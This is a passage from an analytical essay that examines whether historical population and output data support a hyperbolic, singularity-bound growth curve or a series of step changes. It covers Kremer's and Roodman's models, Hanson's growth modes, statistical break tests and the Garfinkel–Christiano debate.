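Garfinkel ran a regression on population up to 1700 and found a confidence interval for B of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. The interval includes steady growth, but it is weak evidence against acceleration if data errors lower the estimate. Garfinkel doesn't rely on the result either, because he thinks the data are too poor for it to matter.

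Christiano objected to the regression for another reason. He would compare growth early and late in the period between the agricultural and industrial revolutions, using dates as far apart as possible. Garfinkel replied that one unusually fast millennium might be chance, and that a regression with a noise term is the way to test that. According to the error formula, Christiano's wide spacing reduces the effect of errors in the level on the estimated growth rate. But comparing two growth rates doesn't show how much such rates normally vary, so it can't determine whether the fast millennium was chance.

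Data errors can bias B in either direction. Random errors lower it, while a compiler who expects population to follow an accelerating curve, as McEvedy and Jones did, raises it. The published figures don't show which effect is larger.

### Testing for a trend break

An economist can also test whether growth changed at a particular date, instead of relating growth to size. The standard test, which Gregory Chow published in 1960, fits one growth rate to the whole series and then separate rates before and after the date. If the separate rates fit much better than chance would explain, the economist concludes that there was a trend break.

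Chow's test assumes that the economist chose the date without looking at the data. In practice, economists pick a date because growth seems to change there, which amounts to searching many dates. Twenty independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the chance of a false alarm in a search is lower than this, but still well above 5%.

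Donald Andrews worked out the correction in 1993. His procedure calculates the test statistic at every date except those near the ends of the series, then compares the largest value with what the largest value would be by chance. If one growth rate may change and the search covers the middle 70% of the series, the 5% threshold is about 8.7, compared with 3.8 for a date fixed in advance. The change in growth therefore has to be about 2.9 times its standard error instead of 2.0. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to several breaks in 1998. Their method finds the set of dates that fits best and tests whether adding another break improves the fit by more than a search would by chance.

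The acceleration at year 1 fails even the easier standard. If HYDE's margins are ranges of two standard deviations and the errors at the three dates are independent, the difference of 0.024 percentage points between the two growth rates has a standard error of 0.024 points. The ratio of the difference to its standard error is therefore 1.0.

These tests also work poorly on long-run series, because the thresholds assume a large number of observations. Maddison's notes in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003) describe estimates for eight benchmark years in two millennia, which yield only seven growth rates. Some of the rates behind the estimates are assumptions, so a test on them is partly a test of Maddison's judgement. For example, he assumes that income per person grew by 0.1% a year in Eastern Europe before 1820, and that it stagnated in France in the second half of the seventeenth century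 because of hunger and war.

Uneven spacing between dates makes growth rates noisier in some periods than in others. The first two dates in Roodman's main series are 5,000 years apart and many of the later ones are 100 years apart, so errors of the same size in the levels produce fifty times as much noise in the later growth rates. A test that assumes equal noise throughout may indicate a change in growth when only the noise has changed. Wide spacing also limits how precisely a test can date a break. If growth rose suddenly in 7000 BCE, the series would show a slightly higher average for the whole 5,000-year interval.

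Interpolated figures can be mistaken for extra evidence. They also let growth change only at dates where the compiler had a figure, so breaks tend to appear there. Joining two sources can also create a break where they meet. Roodman uses McEvedy and Jones for population up to 1400 and Maddison from 1500. In his series, population grows 0.22% a year in the fifteenth century, compared with 0.19% in McEvedy and Jones alone.

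Two papers on world population show how easily a break appears at a badly measured date. *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* (2015) plots 1 divided by population, which falls in a straight line when B is 1, and identifies two lines, one before the Common Era and one during it. The paper describes the estimates for 400 to 1850 as independent and within 10% of their averages, although many compilers copied one another. *Changing the Direction of the Economic and Demographic Research* (2017) dates a major slowdown to about the year 1, from a fast accelerating path to a slow one. Kremer's figures show an acceleration at the same date, and published estimates for that year differ by more than a factor of two.

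### Accelerations too large for error to explain

The larger the error in the turning-point figure needed to explain away an acceleration, the more likely the acceleration is to be real. The table below uses the atlas's population figures, plus Deevey's 1 million for 300,000 BCE in the first row, and shows what the middle figure would have to be for growth to be equal before and after it.

| Periods compared | Growth per year, before and after | Middle figure, millions | Figure that equalises growth, millions | Highest published estimate, millions |
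|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 to 10,000 BCE; 10,000 BCE to 1 | 0.0005%, 0.037% | 4 | 143 | 10 |
| 10,000 BCE to 1; 1 to 1500 | 0.037%, 0.061% | 170 | 231 | 400 |
| 1 to 1000; 1000 to 1500 | 0.044%, 0.094% | 265 | 313 | 345 |
| 1 to 1500; 1500 to 1700 | 0.061%, 0.181% | 425 | 525 | 540 |
| 1500 to 1700; 1700 to 1900 | 0.181%, 0.490% | 610 | 831 | 679 |
| 1 to 1700; 1700 to 1900 | 0.075%, 0.490% | 610 | 1,281 | 679 |

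Some published estimates are high enough to remove the accelerations at the years 1, 1000 and 1500, but none is high enough to remove the others. Removing either the acceleration at the year 1 or the one between 1500–1700 and 1700–1900 would take a 36% error, but only the year 1 has published estimates that far above the atlas.

Population growth still rises sharply after 1700 when large errors in the estates are allowed for. Population rose from 610 million in 1700 to 1,625 million in 1900, or 0.49% a year. If the true figure was 25% higher in 1700 and 5% lower in 1900, which are HYDE's limits, growth was 0.35% a year. The higher figure for 1700 also raises average growth between the years 1 and 1700 from 0.075% to 0.088% a year, so growth still quadruples.

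We can be less certain that population grew faster after 1700 than in the two centuries before. If the true population in 1500 was also 31% below the atlas's figure, again HYDE's limit, growth slowed from 0.48% a year before 1700 to 0.35% after. This is unlikely because it would take three errors at their limits, each in the least favourable direction.

The output figures remove most of that doubt, because income per person rose as well. In Roodman's table, world output grows by 0.19% a year from 1500 to 1700 and by 0.91% a year from 1700 to 1913. For the two rates to be equal, output in 1700 would have to be $840 billion instead of $397 billion, and $840 billion is more than the table shows for 1820. Maddison's first estimates back to 1500 were rough, but they were good enough to emphasise the acceleration that came later, which he wrote in an appendix to the OECD's *The World Economy* was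 their main purpose.

The rise in growth after 10,000 BCE also looks robust to data errors, though only as a difference between long averages. Deevey's early population figures are guesses, but the conclusion hardly depends on them, because growth of 0.037% a year for the preceding 290,000 years would have multiplied the population by a number with more than forty digits. Average growth in that period must have been far slower, even if the population sometimes grew quickly and then crashed.

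These calculations do not determine how growth varied between the dates. Garfinkel is confident that population grew much faster from 1500 to 1800 than from 1200 to 1500, but he notes that the figures for most of the world in those centuries are still "guesstimates". He therefore warns against reading much into the exact shape of the curve.

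## Fitting one accelerating curve to all of history

If growth has always depended on size in the same way, one equation can describe the whole record and extend it into the future. Writing y for population or output, the equation from the first section is:

growth rate = s × y^B

For any B above 0, its solution is:

y = (s × B × (T − t))^(−1/B)

Here t is the year, and T is a fixed date that depends on how large y was at the start. As t approaches T, the quantity in brackets shrinks towards 0, and because the exponent is negative, y grows without limit. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

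A weaker link between size and growth, meaning a smaller B, delays the singularity but doesn't prevent it, because each doubling takes 2^−B times as long as the one before, and that fraction is less than 1 for any B above 0. If the current doubling takes 20 years, it and all later doublings together take 40 years when B is 1, 63 years when B is 0.55, and about 300 years when B is 0.1.

The solution also gives a quick way to check a forecast:

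years left = 1 ÷ (B × growth rate)

If an economy is growing by 3% a year and B is 0.55, the fitted curve reaches infinity in about 61 years. An earlier date requires a higher B or current growth above 3%.

### The doomsday curve for population

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster, with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, fitted this solution to two thousand years of world population estimates. They predicted in *Science* that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Roodman takes the choice of date as a joke. It is unclear how they did the fitting without modern computers, and Roodman suspects that they first settled on the date fairly informally.

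They reasoned that exponential growth needs no contact between people, since two groups that each grow by 1% a year still grow by 1% when counted together. If the growth rate changes with population size, people must be affecting one another. People might slow each other's growth by competing for land, which would make B negative, or speed it up by copying inventions, which would make B positive.

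The table compares population figures from Roodman's series with a curve of this kind. The curve has a B of 1, passes through the 1960 population and reaches infinity on von Foerster's date.

| Year | Estimated population, millions | Curve, millions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 168 | 100 |
| 1000 | 265 | 198 |
| 1500 | 438 | 386 |
| 1700 | 603 | 622 |
| 1900 | 1,563 | 1,603 |
| 1960 | 3,042 | 3,042 |
| 1980 | 4,440 | 4,340 |
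| 2000 | 6,077 | 7,571 |
| 2019 | 7,620 | 25,848 |

The curve fits very well from 1700 to 1960. In early October 2026, five weeks before the date, it gives a population of about 2 trillion, while the world has a little over 8 billion people.

The blogger Scott Alexander says in his post *1960* that population left the curve in 1961. In the annual figures, the departure looks later and more gradual. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, and in about 1974 it fell below the rate needed to stay on the curve in the table. Population itself was below the curve from 1985 onward. Fitting the curve slightly differently would move the last two dates by a few years.

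Population left the curve because people began to have fewer children than they could feed. Worldwide, births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. One explanation, from the economist Oded Galor, is that better technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. Even if birth rates had not fallen, population could not have stayed on the curve, because by 2019 the curve required growth of almost 13% a year, far faster than humans can reproduce.

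### Kremer's mechanism and regression

Kremer explained the curve with an economic model adapted from the demographer Ronald Lee. In the model, each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people therefore produce twice as many inventions a year, so technology improves twice as fast. In a Malthusian world, population growth keeps pace with technology, so a population twice as large grows twice as fast, which is what a B of 1 means.

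To test this, Kremer compared the growth rate between each pair of successive population estimates with the population at the start of the interval. He then found the values of s, B and a constant that best fit the observed growth rates. Using data up to 1960, he estimated B at 1.22 with a standard error of 0.112, so the 95% confidence interval just includes 1. Another version of the regression gave 1.03. Stopping in 1960 leaves out the fall in fertility, so 1.22 describes only the period before population stopped following the curve.

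A standard error is trustworthy only if the regression's errors behave like independent random draws. Without that condition, almost any curve could pass for a good fit, because whatever it missed could be counted as error. For example, an S-shaped curve that levelled off in 1950 would give positive errors at every later date, which would show that the curve had the wrong shape. Kremer checked whether his errors were independent and equally spread. Other writers on very long-run growth rarely did, and most published no standard errors. But Kremer's checks take the population figures as given, so they can't show whether McEvedy and Jones had already smoothed the figures towards an accelerating curve.

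The regression also mishandles random events within an interval. Suppose an economy with a B of 0.55 is 1,000 years from reaching infinite size. A lucky invention that makes it 10% larger also speeds up its later growth, so it reaches infinity 51 years sooner. An epidemic that makes it 10% smaller delays infinity by 60 years. Kremer's regression adds a single error to the growth rate for each interval, even when the interval lasts thousands of years, and ignores how an early shock changes growth during the rest of it. Roodman points out that this makes the regression inconsistent. If its equation is right for five-year steps, it can't also be exactly right for ten-year steps. The regression also probably understates the chance of extreme outcomes.

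### Roodman's model with random shocks

Roodman wrote his technical paper in 2020 and posted it on arXiv in May 2026, with data that end in 2019. It avoids the inconsistency by letting a small shock strike at every instant and carrying its effects forward. With Y for world output, the equation is:

change in Y = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) × dt + σ × Y^(1+B/2) × dW

The first term is growth from reinvesting output, which speeds up as Y rises if B is above 0. The second is a steady gain or, when δ is negative, a steady loss, such as from forgotten knowledge. In the third, σ sets the size of the shocks, and dW is a random step whose variance equals the length of time it covers. The equation can generate many possible histories from one starting point, including some in which the wheel is invented a thousand years later.

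Data from 10,000 BCE onward, taken every ten years after 1950, give an estimate for B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from output in 2019, half of the simulated futures reach infinity by 2047, give or take 16 years. The chance of never reaching infinity is about 1 in 10^69. That figure assumes the equation is correct and will stay correct, so it doesn't imply near-certainty about the real economy.

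Roodman's method is more precise than Kremer's if Roodman's equation is right. When Roodman applied both methods to artificial histories generated with a B of 0.552, the standard deviation of the estimates was 0.05 for his method and 0.136 for Kremer's. Because the artificial data came from Roodman's equation, this test can't show that real history follows it.

The form of the shocks is a weakness. Roodman chose it because financial economists had already solved the resulting equation, but it means that a single B determines how both growth and the shocks rise with the size of the economy. He warns that this might misstate how random history was. His fitted values imply that shocks to one year's growth had a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points in 10,000 BCE and about 10 points in 2019. In his own data, annual growth since 1950 has stayed between −0.7% and 7.3%. The model therefore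 allows for much larger swings in modern growth than anyone has observed, which also makes long stretches of slow growth look less improbable than they should.

The model's good fit to the past is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Roodman chose the model's values to fit that same record. When he simulated 10,000 histories from 10,000 BCE, actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles, but the simulated histories vary enormously. In a smaller set of twenty, output reached infinity by 3000 BCE in one history and still hadn't by 5000 CE in others.

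### How far the estimates move

The forecast depends on where the data start and how often they appear after 1950. Roodman reports four versions:

| Data start in | Figures after 1950 | B (standard error) | Median year of infinity | Chance, from the starting output, of never reaching infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | annual | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 | 98% |
| 1 million BCE | ten-yearly | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 | 61% |
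| 10,000 BCE | annual | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 | 15% |
| 10,000 BCE | ten-yearly | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 | under 1 in 100 million |

B is well above 0 in all four versions, but the median year varies by 32 years, and the last column is even less stable. Under the first version, humanity's economic rise had only about a 2% chance. Roodman considers two explanations for this low figure. The rise may really have been unlikely, but anyone around to study it must live in a world where it happened. Alternatively, the model may be substantially incomplete, which he thinks it surely is. He mildly prefers the fourth version because it doesn't assume that growth worked the same way before humans had language.

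Changing the quantity affects the results more than changing the sample. Applied to population alone, the model gives almost the same B, 0.56, but a median year of 2175, because the fit reflects the recent fall in population growth. Applied to income per person, it gives 2028. However, half of the income paths simulated from 10,000 BCE reach infinity by about 6800 BCE, so the model is clearly unsuitable for a quantity that hardly changed for most of history. Roodman thinks the equation describes total output better than it describes either population or income per person.

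The estimates change less when De Long's income figures replace his. He ended both series in 2000 so that he could compare them. Switching to De Long's figures lowered B from 0.60 to 0.52 and moved the median year from 2031 to 2022, which has already passed.

The comparison also shows that nineteen more years of ordinary growth delayed the predicted singularity by sixteen years. Roodman's preferred series gave 2031 with data up to 2000 and gives 2047 with data up to 2019.

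### What his error tests cover

To allow for errors in the early figures, Roodman gave older data less weight, using HYDE's margins as described earlier. He also tested what would happen if the old figures were all too high or all too low. To lower them, he multiplied each output figure by e^−h, where h is HYDE's margin for that date. This cut output by 63% in 10,000 BCE, 53% in the year 1 and 22% in 1700, but by only 1% in recent years. B fell to 0.49 and the median year moved to 2050. Raising the figures by the corresponding factors gave a B of 0.62 and a median year of 2043.

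These results are reassuring about errors that run in the same direction in every compiler's figures and shrink smoothly over time. They don't show the effect of an isolated error, such as a figure for the year 1 that is too low when the figures around it are right.

A rough calculation suggests, though, that an isolated error would hardly change B for the full record. In Roodman's series, output grew by 0.039% a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1 and by 3.1% a year from 1913 to 2019. Growth was about 80 times faster in the second period, and the geometric mean of starting and ending output was about 1,275 times larger. Those two ratios alone imply a B of 0.61. Raising the estimate of output in the year 1 by 36% would remove the acceleration at that date, but the same calculation would still give a B of about 0.61.

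B is so stable because it depends mainly on the contrast between ancient and modern growth, which is far too large for data errors to explain. But comparing average growth in the two periods can't show whether growth rose smoothly between them or jumped. Roodman's test against exponential growth has the same limit. It firmly rejects a single constant growth rate since 10,000 BCE, but it doesn't rule out several periods of constant growth, each faster than the last.

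### Evidence against a smooth curve

The shape of the curve therefore has to be tested within the historical data. Garfinkel's regression on population up to 1700 gives an interval for B of about −0.2 to 0.5, which excludes Kremer's claim that the growth rate is proportional to population (B = 1). It doesn't exclude a singularity, since even a B of 0.1 produces one. Steady exponential growth (B = 0) also fits, so the pre-industrial figures on their own give little support to any particular curve.

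Roodman also tested whether someone who knew only the figures up to 1700 could have predicted the Industrial Revolution from the curve. He fitted the model to those figures and simulated output in 1820. The actual level, $741 billion, was at the 95th percentile of the simulations, which corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.1. That result alone would be weak evidence against the model. But output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though he refitted the model each time to include the earlier dates. If the model were right, output on three particular dates in a row would be above the 90th percentile about once in 1,000 tries. A run could have started at any of a dozen dates, so the chance of seeing one somewhere in the data is higher, though still small.

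After 1960 the errors go the other way. Actual output is progressively lower in the predicted range, and the last four figures, from 1990 to 2019, are all low. If the model had the right shape, high and low results would come in no particular order. Roodman tested for this, and all four versions of the model failed, with p-values of 0.007 or less. The two versions with annual data also failed a test of whether the results were spread evenly between high and low. The two with data for every tenth year passed that test, but he notes that this may only be because they have fewer observations.

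Nielsen (2016), in *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth*, concludes by contrast that the Industrial Revolution had no effect on the path of growth, in the world or even in Western Europe. The paper fits a curve with B fixed at 1 to Maddison's figures for world output and finds a good match from 1000 to 1955, with a singularity in 1972.

This conclusion comes partly from the paper's choice to plot 1 divided by output, which falls in a straight line when B is 1. All the values from the nineteenth century on are crowded near zero, where large departures from the line are hard to see. The line looks continuous by eye, but its parameters imply output of about $1,980 billion in 1913, while Roodman's figure is $2,767 billion, 40% more. On the plot, that gap is less than 2% of the line's height in the year 1000. The paper also leaves the year 1 out of the fit, since output at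 that date is 77% away from the curve. Roodman's tests deserve more weight here because they compare each figure with a predicted range and don't rely on the look of a graph.

### The slowdown since about 1960

The curve fails most clearly in the period with the best data. World output grew almost ninefold between 1960 and 2019. With a B of 0.55, the growth rate should have more than tripled, but in Roodman's series it fell from 5.0% a year in the 1960s to 3.6% in the 2010s.

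The forecast of 2047 depends on ignoring this gap. By the formula at the start of this section, a singularity 28 years after 2019 requires growth of about 6.5% in 2019, but actual growth was 2.9%. Restarting the curve from the actual growth rate with the same B would move the singularity to around 2080. The model doesn't restart because it predicts growth only from the size of the economy. It treats decades of slow growth as random deviations that don't change the growth it predicts for an economy of a given size.

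Davidson avoids much of this problem by relying mainly on the recent trend for the near term. His explanation for the slowdown is also a reason to distrust the model's dates. If lower fertility broke the feedback loop between output, population and ideas, output no longer affects growth as the curve assumes.

Alexander gives a similar explanation, which he calls very speculative and bases on a conversation with Christiano, but he dates the break in world growth to about 1960. In his account, richer societies kept building machines, but machines such as tractors can't invent things, so extra output no longer led to extra inventors.

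Steady growth is hard to explain by population alone. In the United States, population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet income per person grew by a fairly steady 1.7% a year over the same period. Roodman takes this as a sign that economists lack a convincing theory of steady growth, and so can't rule out that it is a pause in a longer acceleration. He also notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation. Acceleration could resume on this argument, but we can't tell from it when that would happen, and the lack of an explanation for steady growth is not evidence that it will stop.

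### What to make of infinity

Roodman defends the equation partly because ordinary growth theory leads to it. In an example from his plain-language account, labour, capital, skills and technology each start at 1 unit, and output is also 1. If labour, capital and skills double, output doubles, as if someone had built a second copy of the economy. If technology doubles as well, the other inputs become twice as productive and output reaches 4. With four times as much output to reinvest, each input then gains 4 units instead of 1, rising from 2 to 6, and output reaches 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

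Robert Solow's standard growth model of the 1950s avoids this by assuming that technology and labour grow at fixed rates regardless of output, so steady growth is built into the model. When Roodman let output affect every input, steady growth became practically impossible, and the economy normally either exploded or decayed. The outcome could depend on tiny differences in starting conditions. In one pair of simulations, the starting stocks of technology, capital and skills were 0.03117 in one economy and 0.03107 in the other. The first exploded around 1800, and the second never took off.

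No economy can produce an infinite amount, so the equation must fail at some point. Roodman suggests several things it leaves out, such as the time inventions take to spread. The equation has them raise output everywhere at once. Adding delays would keep output finite but could still allow enormous growth. The equation also keeps investment rates and similar quantities fixed, although people would surely change their behaviour in an economy that doubled every few months.

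The remaining omission is natural resources. In another simulation, Roodman added a stock of resources that production uses up and that slowly renews itself. The economy again barely changed for a long time and then took off, but the takeoff exhausted the resources and output collapsed to zero. He hopes this is unrealistic, and the collapse is more extreme than it need be because the model holds behaviour fixed. Still, both versions of the economy look much alike until the takeoff, so a forecaster can't use a good fit to the past to determine which one to expect.

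## Fitting a series of step changes

Roodman's curve underestimates output during the Industrial Revolution and overestimates it after 1960. A smooth curve would make both errors if growth had jumped to a new rate and then stayed there. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 2000) describes all of history as a few such jumps between growth modes, each with a constant growth rate. Hanson calls the three modes in the human record hunting, farming and industry.

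### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson started from De Long's preferred output series. For dates before 10,000 BCE, he used the two newer population estimates that Roodman later criticised, which put the population at about 10,000 in 2 million BCE and half a million around 750,000 BCE. That gave him 54 dates.

His simplest model adds up several economies that grow side by side:

output = size₁ × 2^(t/D₁) + size₂ × 2^(t/D₂) + …

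Each term has a starting size and a doubling time D. A slow term that starts large makes up most of the total until a faster one that started smaller overtakes it. Hanson chose the sizes and doubling times that minimised the squared gaps between the logarithms of estimated and modelled output. Four terms gave an average error of 1.8%, and three fit visibly much worse. The best-fitting hyperbola, a smooth accelerating curve, had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004.

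One of the four terms doubles every 58 years and matches no obvious era. Hanson thought it was there only to slow down the change from farming to industry. He therefore tried a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula, which economists use for things that can partly replace each other:

output = (x^p + y^p)^(1/p)

With p at 1, this is an ordinary sum. A higher p makes the switch from the slow term to the fast one more abrupt, and a p near 0 makes it very gradual. Hanson estimated p at 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. He suggested that farming competed with hunting for land and labour, while better farming freed workers for industry.

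| Mode | Doubling time, sum | Largest from | Doubling time, CES | Largest from | Doublings of output, CES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 8.9 |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | none | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 | over 9.2 |

These figures come from a draft that Hanson revised in May 2000. The final version, dated December 2000, keeps both models. A reader's mailing-list summary from September 2001 gives 904 years for farming instead of 909, and the same 224,000 and 6.3 years for the other two.

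The CES model gives industry a doubling time of 6.3 years, but output in Hanson's data was doubling only about every 15 years. Hanson told a reader who asked about this that the world was still in the middle of the transition, when growth is only half of what it will be at the end. The model therefore implied that world growth would rise to about 11% a year even without a new growth mode.

Roodman objects that the sum model, taken literally, has every later revolution already under way two million years ago, only too small to notice. For example, the term that doubles every 15 years was roughly half of world output in 1903. Halving it every 15 years going backwards leaves enough to feed one person in about 1430, and less before that. Hanson's own explanation for the jumps avoids this problem, because he suggests that a faster mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size,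 density or level of technology. But his equations make growth depend on the date, not on any of these.

### Reading off the next mode

To forecast, Hanson assumed that two features of each transition come from distributions that never change: how much faster the new mode grows, and how many times output doubles before the next mode arrives. He could then use past values to estimate future ones. He had only two speed-ups in output, so he added a third from biology. The largest animal brains doubled in size about 16 times over 550 million years, or about once every 34 million years. He conceded that brain size isn't directly comparable with output.

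In the CES model, hunting grew about 150 times faster than brains, farming about 250 times faster than hunting, and industry about 140 times faster than farming. If growth sped up by one of these factors again, the doubling time would fall from 6.3 years to 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks, respectively.

The sum model gives a much wider range for the next doubling time, from 18 days to 4 years, because its extra term splits the change to industry into a 15-fold and a 4-fold speed-up. Both models have eight parameters, and the CES model's squared error is only 8.5% lower, so the data barely favour its prediction of weeks over the sum model's wider range.

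Hanson's sample dates for the next transition depend on the model and on what he counts:

| Method | If industry lasts as long as an earlier output mode | If it lasts as long as brain growth |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, doublings of world output | 1963, 2032, 2066 | 2162 |
| CES, doublings of world output | 1976, 1996 | 2072 |
| CES, doublings of the mode's own term while it is largest | 2067, 2075 | 2120 |

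Three of these dates had passed before the paper came out, which shows how little we can learn about timing from two or three earlier modes. The missed dates don't refute the model by themselves, since modes may vary in length. Hanson found his timing estimates less reliable than his growth rate estimates.

The forecast also changed between versions. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (June 1998), Hanson expected a faster mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. The May 2000 draft gives a doubling time of weeks, and the final abstract says that history "weakly suggests" one of days. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he forecasts a faster mode within a century or so, with a doubling time of a month or less.

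### How much the forecast can bear

By 2004, Hanson was calling the speed-ups "remarkably consistent", but two or three numbers can easily look consistent by chance. Measured in doublings, the two speed-ups in output are 7.9 and 7.2. If such values follow a normal distribution, the 95% prediction range for the next one runs from −0.2 to 15.3, which means the next doubling time could be anywhere from an hour and a half to seven years. Adding the brain figure as a third observation narrows the range to between three and a half days and seven weeks, so most of the forecast's precision depends on treating the growth of animal brains as an earlier economy.

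Hanson tested both models by refitting them to data up to 1900. The sum model then forecast a 35-fold rise in output by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The CES model forecast only a 22-fold rise, mainly because it put the transition to industry in about 2060.

The years since 2000 provide another test. With Hanson's fitted values, the CES model predicts that output would grow 2.7-fold from 2000 to 2019, and the sum model predicts 2.4-fold. In Roodman's data, output doubled. However, Hanson's series includes De Long's allowance for new kinds of goods. Adding that allowance to Roodman's data, at its average pace since 1800, raises actual growth to about 2.3-fold. The sum model did better in both tests, but Hanson prefers the CES model.

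De Long's allowance also affects the dates. It multiplies modern output by four, a figure he called somewhat arbitrary, and this accounts for two of industry's 9.2 doublings. Without it, industry would have had about 7.2 doublings by 2000, fewer than hunting or farming. The CES sample dates of 1976 and 1996 would move to about 2008 and the mid-2030s at recent growth rates. Whether the next mode is overdue can therefore depend on the allowance.

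The prehistoric figures are even weaker support. In March 2000, before Hanson replaced Deevey's estimates, Finney (2000) quoted a draft on a mailing list. In that draft, the CES model had two prehistoric modes, with doubling times of 1,367,000 and 130,000 years, so the second was only about ten times faster than the first. A tenfold speed-up from a doubling time of 6.3 years would give a next doubling time of seven months instead of two weeks.

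Weiss's own density and area imply a population of 9.65 million, rather than the half a million he gives. If the higher figure is right, population would have fallen to Kremer's 4 million by 10,000 BCE, and there would be no steady hunting growth to fit. Hanson accepts that the early data are poor. He also says in *Testing My Growth Model* that his hypothesis requires the whole forager era to have been one fairly smooth mode, apart from temporary disasters.

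### A single transition

In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel describes the Industrial Revolution as a phase transition. Within a few centuries, some barrier to growth fell or some new feedback loop began, and a slow-growing economy became fast-growing. This account requires neither a regular sequence of growth modes nor rising growth before the transition. He calls Hanson's three exponentials the neatest alternative to a smooth curve, but thinks a messier history is more likely, in which earlier growth followed no clear pattern except that it stayed below a rough ceiling.

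Part of his case is that most prominent economic historians give an account of this kind. They have to explain why the Industrial Revolution happened in Britain. China was about as advanced and had something like 30 times as many people, yet historians usually credit it with very little technical progress in the same period. That is surprising if larger populations simply produce more inventions. Christiano answers that random events can shift a takeoff by about 500 years, so China might have industrialised a few centuries later. Garfinkel reports a near-consensus among economic historians that China was not on track to do so soon.

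Differences between modern countries also suggest that something other than size can hold growth back. South Korea may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea for much of its history, though the two had much in common apart from their institutions. Garfinkel thinks barriers that now affect only some countries may once have affected all of them.

The sources of growth changed as well. As Garfinkel remembers China's economic history, new crops, land reclamation and wider markets explain much of its growth between 200 and 1800, while better machines mattered much less. Almost all energy came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned, and this limited the energy supply. Coal and new ways of moving energy removed that limit. But he accepts that coal mattered little before the nineteenth century, so it can't explain faster growth between 1500 and 1800.

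Economists can also build models in which growth jumps. In one type, an industrial sector overtakes farming once technology is good enough, and total growth rises. Garfinkel isn't convinced by any particular model, but together his reasons make a jump plausible without a measurement of growth before it.

He used Kremer's regression for that. He points out that an economy with no growth before 1700 and steady 2% growth afterwards would also produce a B significantly above 0, even though its growth rate rose in a single jump. He therefore ran the regression on data starting in 10,000 BCE, adding one date at a time. B was not significantly above 0 until the data reached about 1750.

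Giving longer intervals more weight made B significantly positive for most of that time, but the result disappeared when he left out the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when farming began. From 5000 BCE until a couple of centuries before the Industrial Revolution, an exponential curve also had smaller squared errors than a curve with a B of 1. These results are compatible with a single late jump, but data errors weaken them as much as they weaken his regression up to 1700.

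### The argument over priors

Christiano's main objection is that a history with several growth rates has more parameters, and extra parameters help a model fit almost anything. Suppose a forecaster gives smooth curves and step models a 50% chance each, then divides each half equally among 100 possible curves and 10,000 possible step histories. Each curve starts at 0.5% and each step history at 0.005%. The best step history must therefore fit the data 100 times better than the best curve to end up equally probable.

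Garfinkel accepts that simplicity counts, but he gives at least as much weight to historians' accounts and to differences between countries. He says that when growth in something has recently risen, a hyperbola will often be the simplest equation that fits acceptably. He suspects that extrapolating the hyperbola usually fails because the rise was just a phase change. He gives no count of such cases, so his suspicion doesn't provide a base rate.

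Christiano also says that three exponentials fit the figures after 1500 terribly, because world growth kept rising for centuries. He thinks this is the only period whose data Garfinkel considers reliable. Garfinkel replies that growth can jump in every country without jumping in the world as a whole. If ten equal regions each moved from 0.1% to 2% growth, one every twenty years, world growth would climb for about two centuries. The arrival of American crops in Europe and Asia may have added a one-off boost, and most population figures before 1800 are still rough. This defence is reasonable, but it also weakens the hypothesis, because a transition that can be as slow and irregular as necessary could fit almost any rise in growth.

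Christiano also questions how the dates are chosen. He suspects that people find periods of fast growth in random data and call them revolutions afterwards. When he fitted curves to simulated histories, two unrelated curves joined together often looked like a good fit, even though the simulated process had no break. He had the same doubt about the regional archaeological series that Garfinkel used, where researchers seemed to date the start of "intensive agriculture" to whenever population began to rise. Garfinkel was unsure whether researchers define the term that way, but agreed that it would be suspicious if they did.

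Garfinkel and Christiano also disagree about what a long list of changes shows. Garfinkel lists seven differences between farming and industrial societies, including energy, education, transport and finance. Christiano replies that seven causes changing independently would produce gradual acceleration, so Garfinkel must explain why they changed together. Christiano sees an obvious reason for a jump only in the move to farming, when people came to get more food from growing it than from finding it. Garfinkel answers that the changes may have triggered one another, and that historians can know they coincided without knowing why.

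The economic historian Anton Howes takes a view between these two. Each invention or reform raises output by a limited amount, and then the gains stop, as they do with tractors once every farm has one. When such gains come close together, growth looks exponential, and when they are far apart, the economy seems to stagnate. In this view, there may be many steps of different sizes, with no sharp line between a revolution and an ordinary improvement.

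The exchange ended without agreement. Christiano still preferred continuous acceleration, while Garfinkel considered the two histories at least comparably plausible.

### What a fair comparison would need

Much of this argument is about which model fits better, but Roodman pointed out that Hanson's paper, Garfinkel's essay and the comments all failed to define "better". As with Kremer's regression, a good fit means little until someone states how the model's errors should behave.

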